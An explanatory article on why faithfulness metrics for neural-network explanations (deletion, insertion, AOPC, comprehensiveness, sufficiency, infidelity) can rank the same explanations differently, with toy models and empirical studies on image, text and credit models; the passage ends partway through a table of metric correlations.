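# Disagreement among faithfulness metrics for evaluating explanations of neural networks

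## What does it mean for an explanation to be faithful, and how is it scored?

An explanation of a neural network describes why the network produced a particular output. Networks compute their outputs from millions or billions of learned parameters, which people cannot interpret directly, so researchers have built methods that reduce the computation to something a person can inspect, such as a heatmap over a photograph or a few highlighted words. An explanation is faithful when it accurately reflects how the model reaches its output, and a faithfulness metric scores this accuracy. Nearly all of these metrics remove part of the input or the network and measure how the output changes. There are many such metrics, and they can rank the same explanations in different orders.

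People outside research act on these explanations. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) mentions a clinician who wants to know whether a model's diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence, and a developer looking for the source of an error. Its main case is consumer credit. US law requires a lender that turns down an application to give the applicant the principal reasons, and those reasons must be accurate even when a machine-learning model made the decision.

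### Attributions, rationales and circuits

An attribution gives every input feature (a pixel, a word, a column in a table) an importance score for one output. For a loan model, the features might be income, debt and length of credit history. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) gave an image classifier a photograph of several sheep, and its predictions included "cow". Their method hides random parts of the picture thousands of times and gives high scores to the pixels that tend to be visible when the model's confidence in the chosen output is high. For "cow", the high scores fell on the one black sheep. Petsiuk and colleagues suspected that the training data contained few black sheep.

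A rationale marks a subset of the features as important without scoring them. If a classifier labels a film review as positive, the rationale might be the words "a superb final act". Testers often turn an attribution into a rationale by keeping only the highest-scoring features, so metrics designed for one form are also used to evaluate the other.

Circuits describe the inside of the network. A circuit is a subgraph of components and connections that researchers propose as the part of the network that carries out a particular task. The most studied task is indirect object identification (IOI), in which a language model should continue "John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". A proposed circuit for IOI is a list of the components that detect the repeated name and pass the other name to the output.

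### Faithful is not the same as convincing

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation looks to people. Their example is a system trained on human-written explanations to produce a fluent paragraph about each of its decisions. The training makes the paragraph sound right but doesn't tie it to the computation behind the decision. They consider a plausible but unfaithful explanation possibly the worst case, because people will rely on it.

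A faithful explanation can also look wrong to a person. Petsiuk and colleagues imagine a classifier that recognises cars partly by the road underneath them. A faithful heatmap would highlight the road, but a tester who compared it with a human-drawn box around the car would mark it down for doing so. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) makes the same point with a handwritten 3. Highlighting the whole digit looks sensible, but it does not explain why the model chose 3 over 8. Part of the evidence for 3 is the blank space on the left, where an 8 would have a stroke.

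DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) measured this gap in *ERASER*, a collection of seven text datasets in which human annotators had marked the words that support each answer. They compared three ways of scoring words: gradients, which measure how much the output moves when the input changes slightly; the model's attention weights; and LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the input. Attention matched the human markings better than LIME did on five of the seven datasets. But on all seven, deleting the words that LIME ranked highest lowered the model's confidence more than deleting attention's top words did.

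### Why testers remove things

An explanation of a trained network usually can't be checked against the correct one, because the correct one is unknown and finding it is the purpose of the explanation method. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) tried to get round this by generating images from fixed rules, so that they would know in advance which pixels mattered. This worked only with very simple models, and the results did not resemble those they later saw with more complex ones.

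Another approach is to require attributions to satisfy certain mathematical axioms. This is a weak test because, as Tomsett and colleagues note, a map that gives every pixel the same score satisfies several of the proposed axioms but is useless as an explanation.

Testers score faithfulness by intervention. Removing a feature should change the output if the feature matters to it, and change it little otherwise. Testers therefore remove features chosen according to the explanation and track a model score, usually the probability or logit of the output under test (a logit is the raw number that the network converts into a probability).

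Removing a pixel from an image is harder than removing a word from a sentence, because an image classifier needs some value at every position. The tester has to replace the pixel with a baseline, such as black, grey, a blur, random noise or the dataset average. The classifier can mistake this baseline for evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues point out that if a tester uncovers an oval patch of a photograph on a blank canvas, the classifier may well label it a balloon. A survey of these metrics, *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), treats the baseline as a separate parameter that significantly affects the score.

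### Metrics that follow a ranking

Samek and colleagues proposed the oldest of the metrics in wide use, in a paper that first circulated in 2015 and appeared in its journal version in 2017. The tester ranks the regions of an image by importance, removes them one after another with the most relevant first, and records the model score $f$ after each step. With $x^{(0)}$ as the intact image and $x^{(k)}$ as the image after $k$ removals, the area over the perturbation curve is

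$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\left[f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)})\right],$$

averaged over all images in the dataset. It is simply the average fall of the model score, so higher is better, and it rewards a map that puts the most damaging regions at the front of the queue.

In their experiments, each region was a square of 9 by 9 pixels, which they removed by overwriting it with random values. They stopped after 100 regions, or 15.7% of the image. On three datasets of 5,040 images each, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score backwards through the network layer by layer, had the highest AOPC. Maps built from gradients (how much the output changes when a pixel changes slightly) did worse than a random ordering on one dataset.

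The removal can also start with the least relevant features. If the map is good, the model's score should then barely change until many features are gone. Tomsett and colleagues use the same formula for both orders, so a low AOPC is the good result in this case.

Petsiuk and colleagues introduced deletion and insertion in 2018. For deletion, the tester sets pixels to zero from most to least important until nothing remains, then takes the area under the curve of the model score:

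$$\text{Deletion} = \int_0^1 f(x_{-t})\,dt,$$

where $x_{-t}$ is the image without its top-ranked fraction $t$ of pixels. A fast fall leaves a small area, so lower is better. Deletion is close kin to AOPC, which equals the starting score minus the average height of the same curve. If two testers used the same baseline and step size and both went on until the image was empty, the two metrics would put any pair of maps in the same order. In practice testers differ on all of these.

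Insertion starts from the other end. The tester blurs the whole image and restores the original pixels, most important first:

$$\text{Insertion} = \int_0^1 f(x_{+t})\,dt,$$

with $x_{+t}$ as the blurred image after the top fraction $t$ has come back. Here a fast rise is good and higher is better. Petsiuk and colleagues had a reason for using different baselines in the two tests. A blurred canvas has no sharp edges to mislead the classifier, but blurring a small patch hardly removes anything, since a good classifier fills in the missing detail from the surroundings. For deletion they therefore used a constant value.

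The two metrics reward somewhat different maps. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), a paper on another attribution method, reports that deletion scores improve as a map gets sharper, while insertion favours maps that spread importance more widely. None of this was visible at the start. In the original comparison of four methods on two networks, deletion and insertion gave exactly the same order each time, with RISE, the authors' own method, in first place. (LRP, the winner under AOPC, also came from the group that proposed the metric. Samek and colleagues address the worry directly and argue that their test does not depend on the principle behind LRP.)

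### Metrics for selected words

DeYoung and colleagues wanted to score rationales, where there may be no ranking to follow. Let $r$ be the rationale, $x \setminus r$ the text without it, and $f$ the probability of the class that the model originally predicted. They defined two scores:

$$\text{Comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \setminus r)$$

$$\text{Sufficiency} = f(x) - f(r)$$

Suppose the model gives the film review above a 0.90 probability of being positive. Without the rationale the probability drops to 0.35, and with nothing but the rationale it is 0.86. Comprehensiveness is then 0.55 and sufficiency is 0.04, and both are good results. Comprehensiveness measures how much the model loses along with the rationale, so higher is better. Sufficiency measures how much it loses when the rationale is all it has, so lower is better. The name invites the wrong reading: **a high sufficiency score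 means that the rationale was not sufficient.**

Either score can be negative. On one reading-comprehension dataset, LIME's sufficiency was −0.079, which means the model was on average more confident with the selected words alone than with the full text.

For methods that score every word, the tester must first choose how many of the top-scoring words to test. DeYoung and colleagues did this in two ways. One uses the average number of words that human annotators marked in that dataset. The other, borrowed from Samek and colleagues, repeats the test with the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words and averages the results, which are also called AOPC. They also scored random rankings for comparison. On film reviews, LIME had a comprehensiveness of 0.187 and a sufficiency of 0.093, against 0.058 and 0.330 for random rankings.

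They called the best way to measure faithfulness an open question and said their leaderboard was better viewed as a "results board" on which no single metric had priority. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency became standard anyway, and Shanklin and colleagues still use them in 2026 as leading examples of faithfulness metrics.

Work on tabular data uses a similar pair of metrics. The prediction gap on important features (PGI) measures how much perturbing the top-ranked features changes the model's prediction, and higher is better. The prediction gap on unimportant features (PGU) measures how much perturbing all the other features changes the prediction, and lower is better.

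### Metrics that check the numbers

An attribution ranks features and also gives each one a score. If income scores 0.4 and debt scores 0.1, we can read them as a prediction of how much the output will change when the features are removed. Two metrics test that prediction.

Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, defined faithfulness as a correlation. The tester picks many random subsets $S$ of the features, all of the same size, and replaces each subset with baseline values. Each subset yields two numbers: the sum of its attribution scores $\phi_i$, and the fall in the model score. The metric is the correlation between them:

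$$\text{Faithfulness correlation} = \underset{S}{\text{corr}}\left(\sum_{i \in S}\phi_i,\;\; f(x) - f(x_{S \to \text{baseline}})\right)$$

Higher scores are better, and the maximum is 1. There are usually too many subsets of features to test them all, so the score is estimated from a sample, which Bhatt and colleagues concede may be inaccurate. Tomsett and colleagues trace a simpler, earlier version, also called "faithfulness", to Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018). That version perturbs one feature at a time, so it cannot measure the effect of two features that matter only in combination.

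Infidelity, from Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, replaces the correlation with a squared error. The tester draws a random perturbation $I$, subtracts it from the input, and compares the change that the attribution predicts with the change that occurs:

$$\text{Infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_{I}\left[\left(I^{\top}\phi - \left[f(x) - f(x - I)\right]\right)^2\right]$$

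If the attribution predicts a fall of 0.5 and the model score falls by 0.3, that perturbation contributes the squared difference, 0.04, to the infidelity. Lower infidelity is better, and zero means the attribution predicted every change exactly. Doubling all the attribution scores does not change a correlation, but it can make the infidelity much worse.

The formula leaves the distribution of $I$ to the tester, and Yeh and colleagues showed that the optimal attribution depends on this choice. If the perturbations are vanishingly small changes to single features, the gradient is optimal. If they set one feature at a time to zero, the optimal attribution is occlusion, which scores each feature by exactly that experiment. A particular weighting over subsets of features makes Shapley values optimal (these average a feature's contribution over all the orders in which features could be added).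 Yeh and colleagues presented this as a strength, since one formula unifies many methods. It also means that a low infidelity is hard to interpret without knowing which perturbations the tester used.

### Which way is up

The metrics point in different directions, and they also draw on different parts of the explanation:

| Metric | Better | What it uses from the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| AOPC, most relevant first | higher | the order of the features |
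| AOPC, least relevant first | lower | the order of the features |
| Deletion | lower | the order of the features |
| Insertion | higher | the order of the features |
| Comprehensiveness | higher | the selected set |
| Sufficiency | lower | the selected set |
| Faithfulness correlation | higher | the relative sizes of the scores |
| Infidelity | lower | the exact scores |

This table does not apply to every paper, because some authors redefine the metrics but keep the names. In *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024) credit DeYoung and colleagues for sufficiency but measure how often the model's predicted label stays the same when only the top-ranked words remain. Higher scores are better in their version, whereas lower scores are better in the original, so a reader who compares the two papers without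 checking the formulas will misinterpret one set of results.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy, still lists several non-equivalent versions of faithfulness in use, and Shanklin and colleagues argue that the concept itself is not fully specified.

### Keeping a circuit and ablating the rest

The same reasoning applies inside a network. To score a circuit, researchers keep its components running as normal and ablate everything else, replacing the other internal activations with values that carry no information about the current input. Then they check how much of the original behaviour remains. For IOI, the model score is usually the logit difference, which is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". They call the circuit faithful if it alone produces a logit difference close to the full model's. This is roughly the sufficiency test with components in place of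 words, and it has a similar baseline problem. The replacement values might be zeros, averages over a dataset or activations from a different sentence, and the score depends on which values the researchers choose.

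## How can two sensible metrics prefer opposite explanations?

A tester can compute two of these metrics without any error and still get opposite rankings of the same explanations. A model with three features is enough to produce the conflict, and it is small enough to check by hand. Each feature is 1 when present and 0 when removed, and the model score is

$$f = 0.1 + 0.6\cdot\max(A,B) + 0.3\cdot C.$$

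Suppose the model rates film reviews. A and B are two words of praise, "superb" and "brilliant", and $\max(A,B)$ equals 1 if at least one of them is in the text. C is the word "recommended", a separate piece of evidence. A review with all three words scores 1.0, and a review with none scores 0.1.

### One model, two winners

One explanation of the score names "superb" as the important word and another names "recommended". As rationales, these are {A} and {C}:

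| Rationale | Score without it | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Score with nothing else | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A} | 1.0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| {C} | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

{C} ranks higher on comprehensiveness. Removing "recommended" lowers the model's score by 0.3, while removing "superb" doesn't change it because "brilliant" is still there. {A} ranks higher on sufficiency because "superb" alone gives a score of 0.7, while "recommended" alone gives only 0.4.

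The same thing happens with full rankings. Take the orders A, C, B and C, A, B, and average the score after each step:

| Order of importance | Scores during deletion | Mean (lower is better) | Scores during insertion | Mean (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, C, B | 1.0, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.7, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.90 |
| C, A, B | 0.7, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.4, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.80 |

The second order scores better on deletion, and the first scores better on insertion. We know the model exactly and all the scores are correct, so the disagreement doesn't come from an error in either test.

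### Features that overlap and features that need each other

These preferences arise because the $\max$ makes A and B redundant, so removing only one of them has no effect. If we replace $\max(A,B)$ with $\min(A,B)$, which equals 1 only if both words are present, the full review still scores 1.0 and the empty one 0.1, but the preferences swap. Removing A alone now lowers the score by 0.6, so comprehensiveness prefers {A} (0.6) to {C} (0.3). Keeping A alone leaves the score at 0.1, so sufficiency, where lower is better, prefers {C} (0.6) to {A} (0.9). Deletion now prefers the order A, C, B (mean 0.20) to C, A, B (0.30), while insertion prefers C, A, B (0.60) to A, C, B (0.50).

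So comprehensiveness and deletion undervalue a feature that has a backup, and sufficiency and insertion undervalue a feature that needs a partner.

There is a simple way to see why interaction of this kind is necessary for the conflict. The sufficiency of a rationale is just the comprehensiveness of everything outside it, because keeping only the rationale means removing all the rest. If the model adds up separate contributions from its features, with no $\max$ or $\min$, the two losses must add up to the whole:

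$$\text{Comprehensiveness}(R) + \text{Sufficiency}(R) = f(x) - f(\text{empty}).$$

The right-hand side is the same for every rationale (0.9 in the example). If the tester removes features in the same way for both metrics, a rationale that improves on comprehensiveness therefore improves equally on sufficiency, and the two metrics cannot disagree. The equation fails when features interact. For {C}, the two scores add up to 0.9, as they should for a feature that acts independently. For {A}, they add up to 0.3 in the redundant model and 1.5 in the model where A needs B.

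Credit decisions can have the same structure. Shanklin and colleagues describe an applicant whose short credit history and high utilisation (the share of available credit already in use) raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only in combination. A past delinquency adds 3 by itself and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. If we score one-reason explanations on this case, comprehensiveness puts utilisation above delinquency, because correcting the utilisation figure alone would take away the whole 4. Sufficiency puts delinquency first, because high utilisation without a short history adds nothing. They also mention the redundant case, a penalty that applies if either of two factors is adverse. Correcting one factor then leaves the penalty in place, so a test that changes one factor at a time gives credit to neither. (They also prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can each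 reverse one another's rankings.)

### The baseline can decide the winner

In the original three-feature model, removal set C to 0. If the tester instead uses 1 as the baseline for C, "removing" C changes nothing, because it was already 1. The comprehensiveness of {C} falls from 0.3 to 0, which ties it with {A}, and both orders have a deletion mean of 0.80. C therefore loses its advantage on comprehensiveness and deletion, although neither the model nor the explanations have changed. A still scores better on sufficiency and insertion, now by a wider margin. Because C stays at 1, keeping A alone gives the full score of 1.0.

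This happens with real images. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, point out that setting pixels to zero is a poor choice for pictures with a black background because it may not change the output. Other baselines add new evidence. In an example from *Techniques for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2018), a classifier takes a green patch as a sign of grass.

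Testers can replace a missing feature with a constant or with a sampled value. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) catalogues methods that set missing features to zero or draw them at random from a range, from their distribution in the data regardless of the remaining features, or from values that are likely given the remaining features. In a loan application, removing "income" might mean comparing the applicant with someone who earns nothing, with a random member of the population, or with someone whose job and debts are similar. The model could reasonably give a different score in each case.

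Even the word "sufficient" changes meaning with the replacement. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, distinguish three versions, all of which concern the predicted label and not the size of the score:

- A set of features is a baseline sufficient reason if the label stays the same when all other features take fixed baseline values.
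- It is a probabilistic sufficient reason if the label stays the same with at least some chosen probability when the other features are drawn from a distribution.
- It is a robust sufficient reason if no values of the other features, within a given range around the input, change the label.

Suppose the review model outputs "positive" when its score is above 0.5. Keeping A guarantees a score of at least 0.7, so {A} passes all three tests. Keeping only C gives 0.4 with a zero baseline, so {C} fails the baseline test, and it also fails the robust test if the range includes zero. But if A and B are each present with probability one half, at least one is present 75% of the time, so {C} passes a probabilistic test that requires 70%.

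### Inputs the model has never seen

Removing parts of an input often makes it off-distribution, such as a photograph full of grey squares or a sentence missing most of its words. The usual complaint is that the tester then cannot tell whether the score fell because the model lost useful information or because the input had become strange. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) makes this point about removing pixels one after another, where isolated pixels and lost information both contribute to the decline.

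Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think this complaint is not strong enough. They argue that, for a particular trained model, the output unambiguously changed because the tester replaced some features. Including the odd inputs in the training data would have produced a different model.

Their own objection is that people expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from its data. The model learned nothing about inputs it never saw, so its output on them depends heavily on accidents such as its random starting weights. Their example is a classifier that judges the sentiment of single words. To remove the only word, the tester replaces it with a special mask token, which never appeared when the classifier was trained for this task. The word's importance is then the model's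 output for the word minus its output for the mask token. Suppose two copies of the classifier, trained from different random seeds, both give "superb" a 0.95 probability of being positive, but one gives the mask token 0.90 and the other 0.20. The importance of "superb" is 0.05 in the first copy and 0.75 in the second, although both learned the same thing about the word. A faithfulness metric that uses the mask token has the same defect.

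Hase and colleagues tested how much the choice of replacement matters by removing random words from the inputs of trained language classifiers in five ways: hiding them from the attention mechanism, substituting the mask token, cutting them out of the sequence, setting their internal vectors to zero, and averaging over plausible substitute words. They removed the same words each time, so any difference in accuracy came from the method of removal. Accuracy fell least when words were hidden from attention or replaced with the mask token. On film-review sentences, one model was up to 10.45 percentage points less accurate with zero vectors than with mask tokens. Averaging over plausible words was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method, even though it sounds like the most natural option.

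They then tried to prevent the problem by training models on inputs with missing words. Each training batch contained an extra copy of every example, with the same label but only 5% to 50% of its words. This counterfactual training lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets. It made the models up to 22.9 points more accurate on inputs with missing words, and the differences between the methods of removing words almost disappeared.

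It also changed which explanation method looked best. The table below gives average scores, in percentage points, on SNLI, a dataset in which the model decides how two sentences are logically related. The Anchors method searches for a few words that, when held fixed, almost always preserve the prediction.

| | Sufficiency, standard model | Sufficiency, counterfactual-trained | Comprehensiveness, standard model | Comprehensiveness, counterfactual-trained |
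|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 20.0 | 27.1 | 82.2 | 75.3 |
| Anchors | 11.9 | 31.0 | 55.7 | 48.9 |

On the standard models, Anchors scores better than LIME on sufficiency but worse on comprehensiveness. On the counterfactual-trained models, LIME scores better on both. Off-distribution inputs seem to have caused the conflict, but the experiment can't quite prove it, because Hase and colleagues computed new explanations for the retrained models, so the models and explanations changed as well as the metric.

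Hase and colleagues also ran a random search, which tries many arbitrary sets of words and keeps the one with the best score. It reached an average sufficiency of −1.5 on the standard SNLI models, compared with a worse 15.4 on the counterfactual-trained models. They infer that it is easier to find words that push the model's confidence to an extreme when the inputs are off-distribution. A good score on a standard model may therefore partly reflect how easily the model's confidence can be shifted.

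Later work kept the idea but changed how features are removed from the training inputs. Bassan and colleagues object that random removal doesn't determine which features to hide or how many, and that it may hide critical ones and so harm the model. They train a network to output a small set of features along with each prediction. During training, they run it again with only those features intact and penalise it if the prediction changes. This trains the network on the kind of inputs that a sufficiency test will use. But neither approach helps a tester who has to explain a model already in use, because both require training a new one.

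Another option is to build data in which removal looks natural. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) provides synthetic images of birds from which a tester can remove individual body parts, which ordinary photographs don't allow. The edited image shows a bird with a part missing instead of a bird with a grey rectangle over it.

### Patch size, order and summary

Tests on images usually remove patches of pixels, and the size of the patch can create or remove a conflict. If A and B in the redundant model are neighbouring pixels covered by one patch, the test can only remove them together. The patch {A, B} has a comprehensiveness of 0.6 and a sufficiency of 0.3, while {C} has 0.3 and 0.6, so the patch now scores better on both metrics. The model is still redundant, but the test can't detect this because it treats A and B as a single feature.

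Neighbouring pixels usually carry much the same information, which is a reason to use larger patches. But Wickstrøm and colleagues note that large patches produce coarse curves that are hard to tell apart, while very small ones require many runs of the model and can trigger adversarial effects, in which a tiny change to the image causes a large change in the output.

The shape of the removed area also matters. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) distinguishes the information in the removed pixels from the information in the mask, which is the pattern of positions chosen for removal. If an explanation outlines a dog precisely and the tester paints that area grey, a dog-shaped silhouette remains.

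Choosing whether to remove the most important or least important features first amounts to choosing between deletion and insertion. Removing the least important first leaves the top-ranked features until last, so the model sees the same inputs as it would if the tester started with no features and inserted the top-ranked ones first. *Towards Symbolic XAI* (2024) notes that for ordinary attributions the two curves consist of the same values in reverse. This holds only if both tests use the same baseline, which the original versions of deletion and insertion did not.

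Finally, the tester has to reduce many outputs to one number. Two ways of doing this, the area under the curve and the correlation with the attribution scores, can conflict even when the features don't interact. Suppose the model is $f = 0.1 + 0.6A + 0.2B + 0.1C$, again with all features at 1 and a baseline of 0. One attribution gives A, B and C the scores 0.5, 0.4 and 0. Another gives them 0.6, 0.1 and 0.2. Only the first ranks the features correctly, so it does better on deletion, with a mean output of 0.23 against 0.27 (lower is better). But if we remove one feature at a time and correlate the falls in output (0.6, 0.2 and 0.1) with the attribution scores, the second does better, with a correlation of 0.93 against 0.79. Although it ranks B and C the wrong way round, its scores are closer to the sizes of the falls.

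The area can also hide the shape of the curve. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a review of explanation methods, describes an experiment in which integrated gradients (which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline to the input) at first made the model's score fall much faster than the other two methods did. The curve then levelled off, so a test that stopped early would favour integrated gradients more than one that ran to the end. The review links the early drop to adversarial examples, which the other two methods avoided.

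### Forty ways to remove a patch

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) tested combinations of these choices in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*. They ranked a group of standard attribution methods on 100 random ImageNet photographs under 40 set-ups, which combined five ways of filling in removed patches, four patch counts (from 25 to 5,000 per image) and two image classifiers. Across the set-ups, removing the most important patches first produced 17 different rankings, and removing the least important first produced 23.

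The paper opens with a small example of three methods and two kinds of filling. One kind copies patches from a random training image, and the other uses a diffusion model, a generative model that paints in plausible content. Saliency here is a map of gradient sizes.

| Filling | Order of removal | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training image | Most important first | Integrated gradients | LRP | Saliency |
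| Training image | Least important first | LRP | Saliency | Integrated gradients |
| Diffusion | Most important first | LRP | Saliency | Integrated gradients |
| Diffusion | Least important first | Integrated gradients | LRP | Saliency |

Integrated gradients ranks first in two set-ups and last in the other two. To explain the pattern, Blücher and colleagues removed image patches at random, without using an explanation, and averaged the probability the model gave its original class. They call this average the reference out-of-model-scope (R-OMS) score. A high score means the model can still recognise the object in a damaged image.

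The filling affected this score more than anything else. Diffusion gave the highest values. Patches from training images gave low ones even though they consist of natural pixels, presumably because a piece of another object does not fit the rest of the picture. The score also depended on the model's training. Two networks with the same architecture reacted very differently to patches of average colour, because one had been trained with a more elaborate procedure and had learned to ignore blank areas. A person cannot judge from the look of a damaged image how the model will respond.

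This score limits what each test can detect. If random removal leaves the average probability at 0.1, even a perfect explanation can lower it by only another 0.1 in the most-important-first test. In the least-important-first test, where a good explanation keeps the probability up, it can improve on random removal by as much as 0.9. If random removal leaves the probability at 0.9, these limits are swapped. The data fit this account. As the score rose, the differences between explanation methods grew in the most-important-first test (a correlation of 0.88) and shrank in the other (−0.92). The account would also explain why the two middle rows of the table agree. They pair a damaging filling with the least-important-first test and a gentle filling with the most-important-first test, and both pairings leave a lot of room to improve on random removal.

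They propose using both tests. The symmetric relevance gain (SRG) is the average model score when the least important patches are removed first, minus the average when the most important are removed first. The subtraction cancels out the result for random removal, which eliminates most of the influence of the filling. Over the same 40 set-ups, SRG produced 7 different rankings, compared with 17 and 23 for the separate tests, and the remaining differences were between neighbouring methods near the bottom. The variance of LRP's score across the set-ups fell from 0.0110 and 0.0128 in the separate tests to 0.0005 with SRG.

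Blücher and colleagues say that this resolves the disagreement problem. It does fix the dependence on the removal method, at least for these two networks and this group of explanations. But it combines the two tests without settling what they disagree about, as the redundant three-feature model shows. For the order A, C, B, the mean score is 0.60 whether the tester removes the features from the front or from the back, so SRG is zero. For C, A, B, both means are 0.50, so SRG is again zero. All six possible orders score zero, which is also the expected score of a random ranking. SRG therefore cannot distinguish the order that scores better on deletion from the one that scores better on insertion. That may be fair, since Shapley values also give each feature the same credit, 0.3, but it is little help to someone who needs to know whether the model can do without C.

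The filling also still has some influence when the explanation method itself works by removing patches. Shapley values generally scored best when their own calculation used the same filling as the test. In the final comparison, where the test used a simple inpainting algorithm as the filling, Shapley values scored 0.47 when calculated with that algorithm and 0.40 with the worst-performing alternative. LRP, the best method that doesn't remove patches, scored 0.35. Blücher and colleagues find this reassuring because Shapley values beat LRP even with a mismatched filling, but the 0.07 gap between fillings is more than half of the 0.12 by which the matched version beat LRP.

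### Which conflicts would survive perfect measurement?

Even if testers could remove any feature cleanly, so that the model responded to the remaining ones exactly as it was trained to, the conflict over {A} and {C} would remain. It arises because the model treats A and B as interchangeable, and a cleaner test would only measure that more precisely. Deletion and correlation would also still conflict, since an attribution can rank features correctly but assign them the wrong magnitudes.

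Other conflicts should shrink or vanish. Two rankings may differ because a grey square resembles some object, because random weights determine the output for a mask token, or because the filling leaves one test unable to separate good explanations from bad. We can learn something about the test from such differences, but little about the explanations. The reversal between LIME and Anchors on SNLI is probably of this kind, as are many of the conflicting rankings that Blücher and colleagues collected.

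Shanklin and colleagues allow that the baseline may be part of what an explanation claims or only part of how a tester checks the claim, depending on the setting. A lender explaining a refusal can meaningfully compare the applicant with someone who was only just approved or with someone who has excellent credit, and the two comparisons can yield different reasons. Better measurement would not make those reasons agree. With a photograph, hardly anyone wants to know why the model identified a dog instead of a grey rectangle. The rectangle is only filler, so a ranking that changes when a blur replaces it has changed for a reason unrelated to the dog.

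## Do the metrics agree on image and tabular classifiers?

A model with three features proves that two sensible metrics can conflict, but it doesn't show how often they do so on trained networks. Tomsett and colleagues studied this question using a small convolutional network they trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes such as frogs, horses and trucks. The network classified 86% of the test images correctly.

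### A reversal on one small network

They explained the network's output on all 10,000 test images with four attribution methods. Sensitivity analysis scores a pixel by the size of the gradient, and gradient × input multiplies the gradient by the pixel's value. Deep Taylor decomposition works much like LRP, and SHAP approximates Shapley values. They added a fifth map from an edge detector, a filter that outlines shapes. The edge detector's maps look like those of several real attribution methods, but they can't explain the network's output because the filter never uses the network.

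They scored the maps with AOPC in both orders, removing single pixels until 100 of the 1,024 were gone. They also used the one-pixel-at-a-time correlation of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, called the faithfulness estimate in later software. For each metric, they tried two replacements for a removed pixel, the dataset mean and a random colour.

When they removed the most relevant pixels first, gradient × input had the best AOPC with the mean as the replacement, and SHAP had the best with random colours. When they removed the least relevant pixels first, both replacements gave the same ranking, which roughly reversed the earlier order. The edge detector came first, deep Taylor decomposition second, SHAP third and gradient × input last. Sampling error does not explain these results, because with 10,000 images the confidence intervals around the averages were very narrow.

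Tomsett and colleagues think two effects contributed. Edge detection and deep Taylor decomposition both give low scores to large areas of plain colour, and replacing those areas with the dataset mean removes little that helps to identify the object. So both methods do well when the least relevant pixels are replaced first. They do badly when the most relevant pixels are replaced first, because replacing the pixels along an edge with the mean changes its contrast but leaves the outline visible. Random colours destroy the outline more thoroughly, and both methods scored better in this test when random colours were used instead of the mean.

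The other effect involves negative scores. Gradient × input and SHAP can mark a pixel as evidence against the predicted class, and a least-relevant-first test removes those pixels before any others. If the scores are right, the model's confidence should go up. But the network was already more than 99% confident on 59% of the images, which left almost no room for a rise. Both methods did worse than a random ordering in this test, but they did better than random on the 1,600 images where the confidence was 80% or lower.

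Another, simpler reason the two orders needn't agree here is that the tests stop after 100 pixels, so one examines the top tenth of each ranking and the other examines the bottom tenth. A method could easily be good at finding the pixels that matter most and poor at finding those that matter least.

Tomsett and colleagues tested one model on one task. They present the results as an illustration that such metrics can be unreliable and make no claim about how often this happens.

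### Agreement from image to image

Average scores also hide how much the ranking changes between images. To measure this, Tomsett and colleagues borrowed Krippendorff's alpha from psychological testing, where researchers use it to check whether several raters agree. Each image plays the part of a rater that ranks the attribution methods:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the disagreement observed between the images' rankings and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means that every image produces the same ranking, and 0 means the rankings agree no better than random ones. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable.

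The highest alpha in the study was 0.48, for most-relevant-first AOPC after 100 removals with the mean as the replacement, so rankings differed between images about half as much as random rankings would. Even this agreement was partly due to the edge detector, which the metric ranked low fairly consistently. Without the edge detector, alpha was 0.37, and it fell to 0.13 when random colours also replaced the mean. Alpha for the faithfulness estimate never exceeded 0.18. Average scores may therefore be a poor guide to which map best explains a particular image, which is usually what someone relying on a single explanation wants to know.

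They also checked whether the metrics agreed with each other on the maps from a single method. The table gives rank correlations over all the images, with the mean as the replacement unless stated otherwise:

| Metrics compared | Sensitivity | Gradient × input | SHAP | Deep Taylor | Edge detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness estimate and AOPC, most relevant first | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
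| Faithfulness estimate and AOPC, least relevant first | −0.11 | −0.14 | −0.09 | −0.22 | −0.09 |
| AOPC, most relevant first and least relevant first | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
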